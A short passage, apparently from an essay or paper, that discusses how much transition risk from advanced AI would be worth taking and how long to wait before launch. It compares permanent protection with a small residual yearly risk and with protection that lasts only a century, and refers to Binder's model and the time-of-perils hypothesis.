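The last row reaches 100% because permanent safety would make humanity's expected future infinitely long, so any chance of it would be worth taking. Few people would accept that conclusion, and it disappears if the AI leaves even a small yearly risk. If that risk were 0.01% a year, about the most that the time-of-perils hypothesis allows, the highest transition risk worth taking now would be 90% and the best wait would be 49 years. A small remaining risk therefore hardly changes the best launch date as long as the protection lasts. If the protection lasts only a century, the best wait is about twice as long as Binder's model implies.
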